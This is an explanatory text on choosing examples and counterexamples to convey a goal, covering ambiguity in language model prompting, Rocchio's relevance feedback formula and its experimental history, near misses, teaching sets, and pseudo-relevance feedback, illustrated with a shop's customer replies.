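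Ambiguous examples still cause trouble for newer models. For each of two tasks, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared a pool of examples that fit several plausible rules with a pool that more strongly indicated a single rule. Models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters received two, four or eight examples from one pool, and the test questions were the same for both pools. The models were consistently more accurate with the less ambiguous examples, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples. A few examples that distinguish between rival rules are more useful than extra examples that fit all of them.

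Examples can change how a model interprets an unrelated question. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an unclearly worded Russian question that was meant to ask how long crows incubate their eggs. With no examples, the model gave the number of eggs. After a question about the year of Pushkin's birth, it gave the breeding season, and after two short questions and answers, it gave the incubation time. The developers considered this sensitivity undesirable, even though it eventually produced the right answer. This is only one question, but it shows that users may unintentionally convey something about the kind of answer they want through their examples.

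### Asking a question that separates the rules

A system that has several rules left can ask the person to label another case. The best case to ask about is one on which the remaining rules are evenly split. If each rule determines the answer, and p is the total probability of the rules under which the case is good, the expected information from the answer is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Suppose the shop's eight rules are equally likely. Another short, polite, cited reply is good under all eight, so asking about it yields 0 bits of information. A long, rude, uncited reply is good only under the rule with no requirements, so asking about it yields 0.54 bits on average. A short, polite, uncited reply is good under four rules and bad under four, so asking about it yields 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no question can yield. Three such questions are enough to identify the right rule. With a thousand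 equally likely rules, it would take about ten.

Real goals don't come with a list of candidate rules, so a system has to generate them. Piriyakulkij and colleagues use a language model to propose them. In their main design, each candidate is a short description in words with a program that applies it. The system checks the programs against the examples, favours short descriptions that fit, and chooses the question expected to give the most information.

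They also tried the method on a shopping assistant, where the candidates were products. It asked more informative questions than language models that had only been prompted to ask, and was more likely to find the customer's preferred product. In this test, the system had a finite list of products that always included the right one. A system that has to come up with its own candidates could ask excellent questions about a list that leaves out the intended goal.

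When models choose their own tests, they often choose ones that can't reveal their mistakes. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) showed 12 models three items from a narrow category, such as vertebrates, when the hidden rule was a broader one, such as animals. For up to 20 turns, the models could propose another three items and be told whether they fitted the rule. If a model's guess is "vertebrates" and it proposes a horse, a frog and an eagle, it will be told that they fit, as would any other vertebrates. It has to propose something outside its guess, such as three insects, to find out that the guess is too narrow.

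GPT-5.2-Chat did best, identifying the rule in 75% of 100 games. Only 27% of its proposals fit its current guess at the rule, compared with 66% to 82% for models without extended reasoning. The best of those models succeeded in 41% of games. The size principle also misleads in this game, because the examples come from a narrower category than the rule. A learner that assumes three vertebrates were drawn at random from the goal has good reason to guess "vertebrates" first.

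Questions take the person's time and attention, and the person may not know the answer. A manager who can't say whether length matters in general may still be able to judge a particular long reply. If nobody can, the shop first has to decide whether length matters.

### Showing results for several readings

A search engine can avoid asking what a searcher means by returning results for more than one reading of a query, which researchers call diversification. Suppose that 60% of the people who search for "jaguar" want the car and 40% want the animal. If all ten results are about cars, precision (the share of results that are relevant) is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, or 0.6 on average. With six results about cars and four about the animal, precision is 0.6 for the first group and 0.4 for the second. The average falls to 0.52, but everyone finds something relevant, instead of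 only 60%. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a searcher needs one good result or many.

In 1998 Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed a simple way to do this, called maximal marginal relevance. The system builds its list one document at a time, and at each step adds the document d with the highest value of

λ × (similarity of d to the query) − (1 − λ) × (similarity of d to the closest document already chosen)

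The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of relevance relative to variety. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a page about cars is already on the list. A second car page with a similarity of 0.85 to the query and 0.8 to the first page scores 0.025. A page about the animal, with similarities of 0.6 and 0.1, scores 0.25 and comes next, although it matches the query less closely. However, the formula rewards any difference between documents, even one that doesn't correspond to another reading of the query.

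A varied list of search results also makes relevance feedback more useful. If the list includes pages about both the animal and the car, a searcher can show which one they meant by marking a page as relevant. They can't do that if every page is about the car.

Language models can do something similar by drafting a short reply and a long one for the shop to choose from, though somebody has to read both. The approach doesn't suit an AI system that acts without a person choosing first, because the system can't, for example, both grant a refund and refuse it.

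### Taking the cautious reading

The last option is to act only where all the remaining rules agree. With just the dozen good replies, the shop's system would send only short, polite replies with citations. If the right rule is one of the eight, the system will never send a bad reply. But if the shop cares only about citations, the system will hold back three of the four kinds of reply the shop would have accepted. O1-mini was too strict in a similar way in the number game, where it accepted almost nothing beyond the single example.

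The narrow reading isn't always the cautious one, either. If the examples show messages that the system should block, the narrowest rule blocks only messages closely similar to them and lets everything else through. Caution then means reading the examples broadly and blocking some harmless messages. The shop has to decide which mistake is worse before it can say which reading is safer, and the examples don't show which is worse.

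A system can limit the downside of caution by being cautious only where the rules that fit the examples give different answers. After the shop has marked the uncited reply and the rude reply as bad, two rules remain, and they differ only on whether a polite, cited reply must also be short. The system can send replies that are polite, cited and short, hold back anything rude or uncited, and ask the shop about the first polite, cited reply that is long.

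## Turning examples into a search query

When a searcher marks a few results, the system has examples but needs a query. Rocchio's formula builds one from the examples, and search software still uses versions of it.

### Rocchio's formula

The new query is a weighted combination of three vectors:

new query = α × old query + β × mean of relevant documents − γ × mean of non-relevant documents

The mean of a set of documents is the sum of their vectors, added position by position, divided by the number of documents. The weights α, β and γ determine how much the old query, the positive examples and the counterexamples each count.

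The reasoning starts from an ideal case in which the searcher has already judged the whole collection. A good query q should then give relevant documents a high average score and non-relevant documents a low one. If the score is the inner product, the gap between the two averages is

q · (mean of relevant documents − mean of non-relevant documents)

For a query of a given length, this gap is widest when q points in the same direction as the difference between the means. (Most steering vectors are also differences between means.) Real searchers judge only a few documents, so the two means are rough estimates, and keeping the old query helps make up for that. Singhal, Mitra and Buckley report in *Learning Routing Queries in a Query Zone* (1997) that researchers found keeping the old query also keeps the search focused.

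Take a vocabulary of three words, in the order tyre, recycling, plastic. Someone searches for "tyre recycling", which is (1, 1, 0). They mark one document with the vector (1, 1, 0) as relevant, and one about recycling plastic, (0, 1, 1), as not relevant. With α = 1, β = 0.75 and γ = 0.25, the calculation is

(1, 1, 0) + 0.75 × (1, 1, 0) − 0.25 × (0, 1, 1) = (1.75, 1.5, −0.25)

The system replaces the negative weight with zero, so the new query is (1.75, 1.5, 0). The relevant document's score rises from 2 to 3.25, and the non-relevant one's from 1 to 1.5. Both scores rise because the new query has larger weights, but only the change in the weights relative to each other affects the ranking. A page containing only "tyre" and a page containing only "recycling" used to score 1 each. Now the tyre page scores 1.75 and the recycling page 1.5.

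Negative weights are usually set to zero. A weight of −0.25 on "plastic" would count against every document that mentions plastic, including a good article on tyre recycling that mentions it once. The only evidence against the word is that it appeared in one rejected document. With that weight set to zero, the rejected document still affects the query, because it lowered the weight of "recycling" from 1.75 to 1.5.

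The formula can also add words that the searcher never typed. If the relevant document had also contained "rubber", the formula would have added that word to the new query with a weight of 0.75. A page containing "rubber" but neither "tyre" nor "recycling" would have scored 0 with the original query and 0.75 with the new one.

### The 1990 experiments

Salton and Buckley tried three pairs of weights for Rocchio's formula. Weighting relevant documents at 0.75 (β) and non-relevant ones at 0.25 (γ) worked better than weighting both at 0.5 or ignoring the non-relevant documents. So counterexamples helped, but they worked best with less weight than positive examples.

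A simpler method called Ide dec-hi did best overall. It adds the vectors of all the relevant documents to the query without averaging them, and subtracts only the highest-ranked non-relevant document. Ten relevant documents therefore move the query much further than one does, whereas in Rocchio's formula their combined weight is always β.

The table shows results for five of the six collections, in order of query length. Precision here is the average of precision at 25%, 50% and 75% recall.

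| Collection | Average words per query | Precision before feedback | Precision after Ide dec-hi | Gain with Ide dec-hi | Gain with Rocchio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAN | 9.2 | 0.116 | 0.301 | 160% | 156% |
| MED | 10.1 | 0.335 | 0.631 | 88% | 68% |
| CACM | 10.8 | 0.146 | 0.270 | 86% | 75% |
| INSPEC | 15.6 | 0.137 | 0.214 | 56% | 33% |
| CISI | 28.3 | 0.118 | 0.174 | 47% | 19% |
| Average | | | | 87% | 70% |

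Ide dec-hi gained more on collections with shorter queries. Salton and Buckley's explanation is that short queries are often incomplete, so they benefit most from words taken from relevant documents. Consistent with this, methods that added new words did better than methods that only reweighted the searcher's own. But the five collections also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of query length. The sixth collection, NPL, had the shortest queries, at 7.2 words. Ide dec-hi gained 108% there when the document vectors contained only whether a word was present, not how often it occurred. With the weighted vectors that suited the other collections, it gained 46%.

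The choice of collection could matter more than the choice of method. Probabilistic methods weight each word by how much more often it occurs in relevant documents than in others. One of them had the best result of all on CRAN, a 170% gain in precision, but lowered precision by 2% on INSPEC.

Percentage gains also look large when the starting score is low. MED's precision rose by 0.30 and CRAN's by 0.19, but CRAN's percentage gain is higher because its starting score was about a third of MED's. Removing the 15 judged documents also lowered the starting scores, because those documents included the first search's best results.

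Salton and Buckley considered their first search high-quality, but it was weak by later standards, and improvements to a weak system may not carry over to a strong one. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (2016) reproduces a chart from 2009 that plots published improvements in retrieval. For each test collection, the chart also shows the highest score that the organisers of TREC, the retrieval conference, recorded in the year the collection came out. The improved systems almost never beat that score. The 87% is therefore good evidence that examples can repair a short, incomplete query, but a poor guide to how much they would add to a good search engine.

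The best weights also depend on how the system collects its counterexamples. Singhal and colleagues used Rocchio's formula to learn a profile of a user's interests from past articles and apply it to new ones. In one version, they treated every document not known to be relevant as non-relevant. Average precision on one of their two test sets was then highest, at 0.397, with α = 8, β = 32 and γ = 64. This γ is twice β, while Salton and Buckley's best γ was a third of β. Most documents in a large collection are unrelated to the query and contain few of its words, so their mean is close to zero for those words, and γ must be large for that mean to have much effect.

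### When the formula works

The first query has to return at least one relevant result. Otherwise the formula has no positive examples and can only move the query away from what the searcher rejected. The gardener with wilting tomatoes would have this problem if all the useful articles used the fungus's Latin name and described the symptoms in words the gardener didn't type. Misspelt queries and queries in the wrong language fail for the same reason.

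The relevant documents also have to resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of the collection, because the formula represents them by their mean. Salton and Buckley suggested that feedback may work better on technical collections with precise queries, because the relevant documents may all lie in one small area.

The method can fail badly when the relevant documents form two separate clusters. Suppose a searcher wants articles about the history of Burma, which changed its English name to Myanmar in 1989. They mark an old article that uses only "Burma" and a recent one that uses only "Myanmar". With one position for each name, and every vector scaled to length 1, these are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their mean is (0.5, 0.5). An irrelevant page, such as a list of countries that have changed their names, uses both words equally and has the vector (0.71, 0.71). With the mean as the query,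 the scores are:

- Burma article: 0.5
- Myanmar article: 0.5
- List of renamed countries: 0.71

The irrelevant page comes first, ahead of both documents that the searcher marked as relevant.

Keeping the old query doesn't solve this. If the searcher typed "Burma", then with α = 1 and β = 0.75 the new query is (1.375, 0.375). The Burma article now comes first with a score of 1.375, but the list scores 1.24 and the Myanmar article only 0.375.

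Different weights wouldn't help either. With a query (a, b), the two articles score a and b, and the list scores 0.71 × (a + b). For both articles to outscore the list, a + b would have to be larger than 1.42 × (a + b), which is impossible if neither weight is negative. Negative weights could put both articles above the list, but pages that mention neither name would then rank above all three. The searcher needs two queries, one for each cluster. The shop would have the same problem if it marked both short apologies to angry customers and long instructions to confused ones as good replies. Their average, a medium-length reply that apologises a little and explains a little, might suit nobody.

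In *Relevance feedback*, Raiber and Kurland found that several leading methods retrieved significantly better with a query built from some of the relevant documents than with one built from all of them. They proposed building a query from each subset and using the queries together.

Search systems that use neural networks have the same weakness. They compare embeddings, which are vectors that a network computes from a text or an image, and most compute one embedding per query. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that when the relevant documents are spread out, training pushes the query's embedding towards the centre of the clusters. In *Beyond Single Embeddings*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four such systems on questions with several correct answers, such as which countries a basketball team had drafted players from. All four did worse as the relevant documents'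 embeddings got further apart.

To isolate the cause, Chen and colleagues made an artificial task in which each query had five targets that lay far apart. A model that produced one vector per query found all five targets for at most 21% of the queries. On one version of the task it never found all five, probably because some of the targets were exact opposites, and the mean of two opposite vectors is zero, which has no direction. A model that produced several vectors per query found every target every time.

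On real questions, the model with several vectors beat the single-vector model by only 4% on one dataset and 21% on another. The gains were 5% and 144% on the questions whose relevant documents were furthest apart. In both datasets, the relevant documents for a question were usually much more similar to each other than to other documents, so a single vector was often good enough.

### Present uses

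Current software applies the formula to embeddings with few changes. Qdrant is a vector database, a program that stores embeddings and finds the ones most similar to a query. By default, it turns examples into a search vector by doubling the average of the positive examples and subtracting the average of the negative ones, according to Qdrant's *Explore the data*. This is Rocchio's formula with β = 2, γ = 1 and no old query. Negative numbers don't need to be set to zero here, because a position in an embedding doesn't stand for a word. Qdrant's separate relevance feedback feature requires a second model to judge the results and three weights that developers have to fit to their own data, according to *Searching From Examples and Feedback*.

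Some systems no longer subtract counterexamples. *AiSearch* (Koksal, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search engine for images and video in which users give results a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

The system computes a new embedding from each approved image together with the user's original text, then averages these embeddings to get the next query. Rejected images don't change the query, but the system removes them from the results, along with anything whose cosine similarity to them is above 0.95. Rejecting a photo of a road bike therefore also removes near-copies of that photo, but not other road bikes. Koksal and colleagues tested how well their system detects unusual events in surveillance video, and those tests don't show how well the feedback works.

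Averaging can also make a search faster without changing its goal. *Dynamic Query Modification for Binary Locality Sensitive Hashing* (Claydon, Connor and Dearle, 2026) builds on a fast search method that sorts vectors into groups and looks only in the query's group. A query usually isn't at the centre of its nearest neighbours, so some of them end up in other groups. Moving the query towards the neighbours' centre during the search cut indexing and query times by up to 40%.

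A larger change is that the examples may now come from a language model. In a method called HyDE, a model writes several passages that might answer the query, and the system treats them as relevant documents. Jedidi and Lin (2025), in *Revisiting Feedback Models for HyDE*, compared ways of using these passages in keyword search on 14 datasets. With passages from the model gpt-oss-20b, the first 20 results contained the following share of the relevant documents, on average:

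- No feedback: 28.8%
- Query and passages joined into one long text: 29.5%
- Equal average of the query and the passages: 32.5%
- The best method that joins texts, which repeats the query to give it more weight: 33.3%
- Rocchio's formula, with α = 1 and β = 0.75: 34.7%

Averaging the query equally with eight passages gives the query a ninth of the total weight. Rocchio's formula gives it 1/1.75, or 57%, which probably explains much of the difference between the two methods.

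In *A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs*, the same researchers, Jedidi and Lin (2026), then varied where the examples came from. They used Rocchio's formula without counterexamples on 13 search tasks. They tested BM25, a standard keyword method, and two versions of the neural system Contriever, one further trained on labelled search data. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give more credit for relevant documents near the top of the first 20 results.

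| Source of the examples | BM25 | Contriever | Contriever with further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 36.5 | 30.4 | 40.4 |
| Top eight results, unchecked | 37.3 | 28.5 | 36.7 |
| Top results that a language model rated highest | 43.0 | 35.6 | 42.5 |
| Passages that a language model wrote | 44.5 | 37.1 | 43.4 |
| Highest-rated results and written passages | 45.2 | 39.5 | 44.6 |

Unchecked results made both neural systems worse, while checked results improved all three systems. The formula was the same throughout, so the differences come from the examples. A passage that a model writes from the query alone can reflect only the model's interpretation of the query. If the model interprets "jaguar" as the car, its passages will move the query further from the animal.

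Keyword search also benefited more from good examples than neural search. BM25 scored 46.1 when given highly rated documents that the further-trained Contriever had found. Contriever scored 42.5 with the same documents, although it had started 3.9 points ahead.

Averaging may be part of the problem. Tu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Posterior Feedback Fusion for Query Reformulation in Dense Retrieval*, point out that an average treats each document as a complete target. Suppose someone searching for a good laptop gets one useful document about battery life and another about weight. The document about weight isn't evidence against battery life, but averaging it in still pulls the query away from battery life.

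The loss grows with the number of documents. Suppose K equally reliable documents each support a correction to the query in a different direction, all at right angles. Let τ be the weight of each document and λ the strength with which the method holds the query to its original position. Averaging then keeps this share of each correction:

τ / (λ + Kτ)

If λ and τ are equal, one document gets half of its correction, but four documents get only a fifth each. Tu and colleagues instead let each document influence the query only along the direction it supports. Each document's share is then τ / (λ + τ), which stays at half for any number of documents. Their method had the best overall results in tests with several neural search systems. It still produces a single query, so it can't rank both the Burma and Myanmar articles above a page that lies between them.

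## Choosing how many examples and counterexamples, and which

The more documents are averaged, the less the average reflects each one, so extra examples may add little to a query or even make it worse. The choice of examples can matter more than their number.

### How much each further example adds

In the summer of 2003, a six-week workshop brought together 28 researchers to study why search systems do well on some requests and badly on others. *Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop* (Harman and Buckley, 2009) describes an experiment in which eight systems each ran the same 150 searches. For each search, a system took the top results from its own list, discarded the irrelevant ones, and used the rest to add 20 words to the query. It repeated this with 36 different numbers of top results, from 1 to 100. This imitates a searcher who reads further down the results each time and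 correctly judges whether each one is relevant.

Average scores rose slowly but steadily as the list got longer. Three of the systems started with nearly the same mean average precision but gained very different amounts:

| System | Without feedback | Highest score with relevant documents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 0.201 | 0.292 | 45% |
| Waterloo | 0.198 | 0.316 | 60% |
| Sabir | 0.204 | 0.370 | 81% |

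A searcher would probably see smaller gains than these, because the scores appear to include the documents the systems had already used as examples.

The overview also summarises a short paper by Warren and Liu (2004), *A review of relevance feedback experiments at the 2003 reliable information access (RIA) workshop*. They found that after about six relevant documents, each further one helped less, and that using a large number usually lowered the score. Some relevant documents lowered the score for all eight systems.

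Average performance can rise steadily even if too many examples hurt some searches, because the average covers searches with very different numbers of examples. Extending the list from 50 results to 55 might give a difficult search its first relevant document and an easy search its thirtieth. If the difficult search then improves from 0.05 to 0.15 and the easy one falls from 0.50 to 0.48, the average rises from 0.275 to 0.315. Many other searches won't change, because the five new results include nothing relevant. This explanation fits the design of the experiment, though the averages alone can't confirm it.

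*Relevance Feedback Track Overview* (Buckley and Robertson, 2008) describes a 2008 TREC test that gave every system the same examples. Each system ran 264 searches five times: with no examples, one relevant document, three relevant and three non-relevant documents, ten judged documents, and 40 to 800 judged documents. The organisers removed the documents in the largest set from all the results before scoring them.

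No more than a third of the systems improved at every step, but most improved at most steps. Buckley and Robertson couldn't tell how many of the setbacks came from poorly tuned systems and how many from noise in the scores, since the scores rest on judgments that a second judge often disagreed with. On the 31 searches with the most thorough judging, Sabir's system went from an average of 1.5 relevant documents in its top ten to 4.4. The University of Glasgow's system had the best top ten without examples. Adding examples didn't improve its top ten, but did improve its results further down the list. Even with the largest set of examples, many systems did worse than the best systems did with none.

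About six good examples is a reasonable place to start, but these results don't give a number that suits every system. A system that already does well may need none.

### Correct examples that mislead

A relevant document can still be a bad example. *Luhn Revisited* (Dehghani, Azarbonyad and colleagues, 2016) describes a search for "Nobel prize winners" in which the seventh relevant document was about Yasser Arafat. It was relevant because he had won the peace prize, but it ended with a discussion of the Middle East. That discussion added unrelated words to the query, and the score of every existing feedback method in the comparison fell substantially.

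To prevent this, many methods give less weight to words that are common throughout the collection. In this search, one such method made the problem worse. It reduced the weight of "year" and "time", which left more for the other words, and the weight of "Palestinian" rose from 0.013 to 0.022.

In *Poison pills*, Terra and Warren (2005) looked for harmful examples by giving several search systems one relevant document at a time. According to Dehghani and colleagues, more than 5% of the relevant documents lowered precision in every system, and a third of the searches had at least one such document.

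Dehghani and colleagues instead added relevant documents to a growing set and compared the score before and after each addition. They rated each feedback method by the number of documents that helped minus the number that hurt, divided by the number tested. Six existing methods had ratings between 0.78 and 0.91 across three collections. A rating of 0.78 means at most 11% of the documents hurt the score, because 89% minus 11% is 78%, and the limit falls to about 5% for a rating of 0.91.

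Their own method scored between 0.93 and 0.96. It separates the words in the examples into those common in the whole collection, those frequent in only one example, and those the examples share, then builds the query from the shared words. It could mistake a real part of the goal for noise if only one example covers it. If a searcher marks five articles that use "Burma" and one that uses "Myanmar", the query could omit "Myanmar".

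Long documents are especially likely to mislead, because more of their text can be off topic. Allan (1995), in *Relevance Feedback With Too Much Data*, tested three ways of handling them on 50 searches. The system learned each query from relevant documents in one collection and searched another, so none of the examples could count towards the score. The last three columns give average precision as a percentage.

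| Results checked | Relevant ones among them, on average | Whole documents | Best 300-word passage of each | Only documents of up to 300 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 30.0 | 30.4 | 28.6 |
| 50 | 27.8 | 30.2 | 32.7 | 30.7 |
| 100 | 49.2 | 29.7 | 32.4 | 31.3 |
| 1,000 | 193.8 | 29.6 | 32.1 | 31.8 |

Using 194 whole documents as examples worked slightly worse than using three or four. Passages worked better throughout, even though nobody had marked the relevant part of each document and the system took the part that best matched the query. Discarding long documents helped only when there were plenty of others. Among the top five results, discarding long documents left an average of 0.8 relevant documents per search, so some searches had no examples.

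The shop can look for harmful examples by leaving each one out in turn and testing the system on held-out replies:

effect of an example = score with all the examples − score without that one

Suppose the system labels 41 of 50 held-out replies correctly with all ten examples, and 46 when one example, a long reply about three different problems, is removed. That example's effect is −5, so it seems to do harm. The shop should check this on other replies before acting on it, because a difference of one or two replies could easily be chance and the largest of ten differences tends to exaggerate the true effect. The method also misses some harmful examples. If two examples mislead the system in the same way, removing only one may change nothing, so the shop has to remove both to see the harm.

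The shop can sometimes keep a harmful example by cutting the reply down to the part that shows what it wants, or by adding other examples that cover the same problem without the distraction.

### Counterexamples don't form a group

Counterexamples helped modestly in Salton and Buckley's experiments, where most searches also had positive examples. *A Study of Methods for Negative Relevance Feedback* (Wang, Fang and Zhai, 2008) examined the case where a searcher has looked at ten results and found none relevant. With no relevant documents to add, subtracting the average of the ten, as Rocchio's formula does, always made the remaining results worse.

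The formula fails because rejected documents have little in common, since a document can fail to meet a searcher's need in any number of ways, while relevant documents all meet the same need. Wang and colleagues tested this by building one word profile from the relevant documents a searcher had seen and another from the rejected ones, then comparing both with the next 50 results. The relevant profile had an average similarity of 0.0039 to relevant documents and 0.0024 to non-relevant ones. The rejected profile had an average similarity of 0.0034 to non-relevant documents and 0.0032 to relevant ones, a difference too small to be much use in separating them.

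It works better to keep the rejected documents separate and penalise each new document according to the one it most resembles:

new score = old score − β × (similarity to the closest rejected document)

Suppose someone searching for the animal "jaguar" rejects a page about the car and a page about the Jacksonville Jaguars, an American football team. If each page is a vector with one position for cars and one for football, the rejected pages are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their average is (0.5, 0.5). Another car page, (1, 0), has an inner product of 1 with the rejected car page but only 0.5 with the average. Comparing it with the rejected car page therefore penalises it twice as much as comparing it with the average.

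Wang and colleagues also limited the penalty to the documents closest to a rejected one. Otherwise, a page about gardening could move up the list just because it isn't about cars or football. A counterexample is good evidence against items very like it, but almost no evidence about the rest. Koksal and colleagues' image search takes this further by removing only near-copies of a rejected image.

The benefit of keeping counterexamples separate depended on how the system represented documents. With a method that compares word probabilities, separate counterexamples raised mean average precision from 0.029 to 0.036 on news articles and from 0.026 to 0.033 on government web pages, compared with 0.033 and 0.030 for a single combined profile. With vectors of weighted words, separate counterexamples barely helped on news and made no real difference on web pages, where a single average with a limited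 penalty did better. One likely reason is that a vector from a single document can give too much weight to rare strings, such as "xxxxx" on one page about mining.

All these searches still worked badly after feedback. The improvement would probably be smaller on new searches, because the researchers reported each method at its best settings for the searches they tested. But the gains grew as the number of rejected documents rose towards ten, so extra counterexamples can be useful if the system doesn't average them.

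The shop's bad replies are just as varied. A rude reply and a reply that promises the wrong refund have little in common, so the shop should group its counterexamples by the reason for rejecting them.

### Near misses

A near miss is a counterexample that almost fits the goal. The computer scientist Patrick Winston used the term in 1970 for a program that learned to recognise structures built from toy blocks. After seeing an arch, the program might see the same blocks with the two uprights touching, labelled as not an arch. Since nothing else had changed, the program could conclude that an arch needs a gap between its uprights.

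More distant counterexamples narrow things down less. Suppose each candidate rule is a list of required features, and a known good reply has all the features on every list. A bad reply that lacks k of these features excludes only the rules that require none of the k. If the shop has no other counterexamples yet, the share of rules it excludes is

1 / 2ᵏ

A counterexample that lacks one feature excludes half the plausible rules. One that lacks five excludes about 3%, because almost all of those rules already reject it.

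Search experiments suggest the same. Singhal and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that using only the non-relevant documents close to the query works better for learning what a person wants than using all the non-relevant documents in a collection.

Near misses are harder to use than distant counterexamples because so much of their content fits the goal. In *The Healing Power of Poison*, Dehghani, Abnar and Kamps (2016) gave search systems non-relevant documents as if they were relevant. In a collection of news articles, the top ten results for each query included a total of 1,404 documents that judges had marked as non-relevant. Of these, 82 improved the search on their own with all three feedback methods tested, and another 205 did so when added to relevant documents. One of the helpful documents, for the query "creativity", was about the founder of a company called Creative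 Technology. The searcher wanted definitions of creativity, which the document didn't give, but it contained words such as "innovation" that led to documents that did. Some of the other helpful documents may have been relevant ones that the judges had mislabelled.

A system that subtracts a whole near miss can lose useful features along with the wrong one. Subtracting the near miss from a similar positive example reduces this problem. If a good reply is (1, 1, 1) and the near miss is (1, 1, 0), the difference is (0, 0, 1), which contains only the feature that separates them.

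Labels on near misses also need more care, because a wrong label can exclude the intended rule and people are probably more likely to mislabel close cases. Near misses are therefore the replies most worth having a second person check.

### Covering the varieties of the goal

The top results of a search tend to resemble each other, so a searcher who judges all of them may give much the same information several times. In *Active Feedback*, Shen and Zhai (2003) compared judging the top few results with judging documents spaced apart in the ranking, and with judging the central document from each cluster of results. The top few were often less useful than a more varied selection.

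In 2009, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs TREC, directly tested the choice of examples. Each research group chose one or two sets of five documents for every search, and three to five other groups then used those sets as feedback (NIST, *Overview*). One group chose documents to represent the different topics a query might cover (NIST, *Proceedings*).

The University of Waterloo's system had a mean average precision of 0.053 without feedback. NIST's *Relevance Feedback Track results* list the system's scores with feedback sets from four other groups as 0.036, 0.045, 0.057 and 0.089. Two sets made the search worse, and the best gave more than twice the score of the worst. The sets probably differed in how many relevant documents they contained as well as in variety, so the scores show that the choice of set mattered but not which way of choosing was best.

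If the varied examples form separate clusters, each cluster needs its own query, or whatever equivalent the system allows.

For the shop, the varieties are kinds of message, such as late parcels, refunds and complaints. The shop needs examples of good replies to each kind. Within each kind, it should vary features that don't matter, such as who wrote the reply, so that they don't become confounds.

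### Letting the system or a teacher choose

In active learning, the system chooses which items a person will label. With a teaching set, someone who knows the goal chooses examples that together identify it. Both approaches can require far fewer labels than selecting examples at random.

Suppose the shop accepts replies up to a certain length, which could be anything from 1 to 1,000 words, and its past replies are spread evenly over that range. The number of labels it needs depends on who chooses the replies:

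- If the shop labels replies at random, it takes about 200 labels to narrow the limit to a range of 10 words.
- If the system chooses a reply from the middle of the remaining range each time, it takes seven.
- If a manager knows the limit, two replies are enough to show it exactly: one at the limit, marked good, and one that is a word longer, marked bad.

Real goals rarely lie along a single line like this. One common way to find informative items is to train several versions of a system on the labels collected so far, then label the items on which they disagree. This method misses a confound that all the versions have learned, because they will agree on the items that would reveal it. Some of the labels should therefore go to items chosen at random. The method can also select garbled or very unusual messages, which matter less than common ones.

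Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns gave a measure of how few examples a teacher needs, called the teaching dimension. For each rule h in a set of rules H, one finds the smallest set of labelled examples that fits h and no other rule in H. The teaching dimension is the size of that set for the rule that needs the most examples:

TD(H) = max over h in H of (size of the smallest set that identifies h)

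For the length limit, it is 2.

If the rules are lists of required features, the teacher can start with a positive example that has the required features and none of the others, which shows that the others are unnecessary. The teacher then adds one near miss for each required feature, with only that feature missing. A rule that requires r features therefore takes r + 1 examples. With twenty features, there are more than a million such rules, but any of them can be taught with at most 21 examples. The three extra replies that settled the shop's rule about short, polite and cited replies were a teaching set of this kind.

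These numbers hold only if the learner considers the same rules as the teacher and drops any rule that conflicts with an example. Si and colleagues' language models didn't reliably drop such rules, so similar models may need several examples for each distinction.

Another objection to teaching sets is that a manager who can find the longest acceptable reply knows the limit and could write it down. Active learning is more useful to someone who can judge replies but can't state the rule. A teaching set is most useful alongside a written rule, to correct a misreading the manager can foresee.

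### Selection for language models

Recent experiments with language models have produced mixed results on how much it helps to select examples carefully. Spangher and colleagues found that selected examples did no better than arbitrary ones, but *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* reports that less ambiguous examples consistently helped.

Much of the difference probably comes from how unclear the goal still was. Spangher and colleagues' models already had a definition of each concept, whereas the ambiguous examples in the other study fit several plausible rules. Glasgow's search system was in a similar position to the models with definitions, because it had little to gain from examples in its top ten. The choice of examples should matter most where a model would otherwise guess wrong, and testing the model without examples shows where that happens.

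Including an explanation with each example can also help. Worked reasoning helped GPT-4o in Padmanabhan and colleagues' number game, and the shop could likewise add a sentence to each near miss explaining why it rejected the reply.

### A procedure for choosing examples

The shop can build its set in this order:

1. Set aside some labelled replies for testing, including a random sample of ordinary ones. Run the system on them with the written definition alone, and note the mistakes.
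2. List the kinds of message on which it makes mistakes. Choose about six good replies that cover these kinds, and vary their length, author and other incidental features. If there are more than six kinds, use at least one reply for each.
3. Cut long replies down to the part that shows what the shop wants.
4. For each likely misreading of the goal, add a near miss that differs from a good reply in one respect. Record the reason for rejecting it, and keep counterexamples with different reasons apart.
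5. Ask staff to label a few new replies on which versions of the system disagree, along with a few chosen at random. Add those that correct a mistake.
6. Leave out each example in turn and test again. Shorten, replace or remove any that repeatedly lower the score.
7. Add further examples a few at a time, and stop when they no longer improve the score. Then test the final set on labelled replies that played no part in any of these choices.

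## Adding feedback over several rounds without losing the goal

People have to label every example in the procedure above, and each further round takes more of their time. Search systems can avoid this cost with pseudo-relevance feedback, in which the system supplies its own examples. It has four steps:

1. The system searches with the original query.
2. It assumes that the top results, often the first 10 or 20, are relevant.
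3. It builds a new query from them, for example with Rocchio's formula and no counterexamples.
4. It searches again with the new query.

The system can repeat the last three steps several times before the searcher sees any results.

### What happens when nobody checks the examples

The method mostly works, according to *Pseudo relevance feedback* (2008), a textbook page from Stanford NLP. But if the top results for a query about copper mines are all about mines in Chile, the new query may bring back other documents about Chile. When feedback from unsuitable documents changes what a search is about, this is called query drift.

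Irrelevant documents are common among top search results. Albishre (2026), in *Breaking the Top-k Assumption in Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, ran 97 queries through the keyword method BM25 and found that on average 42.6% of the top ten results were irrelevant. For about a quarter of the queries, even the first result was irrelevant.

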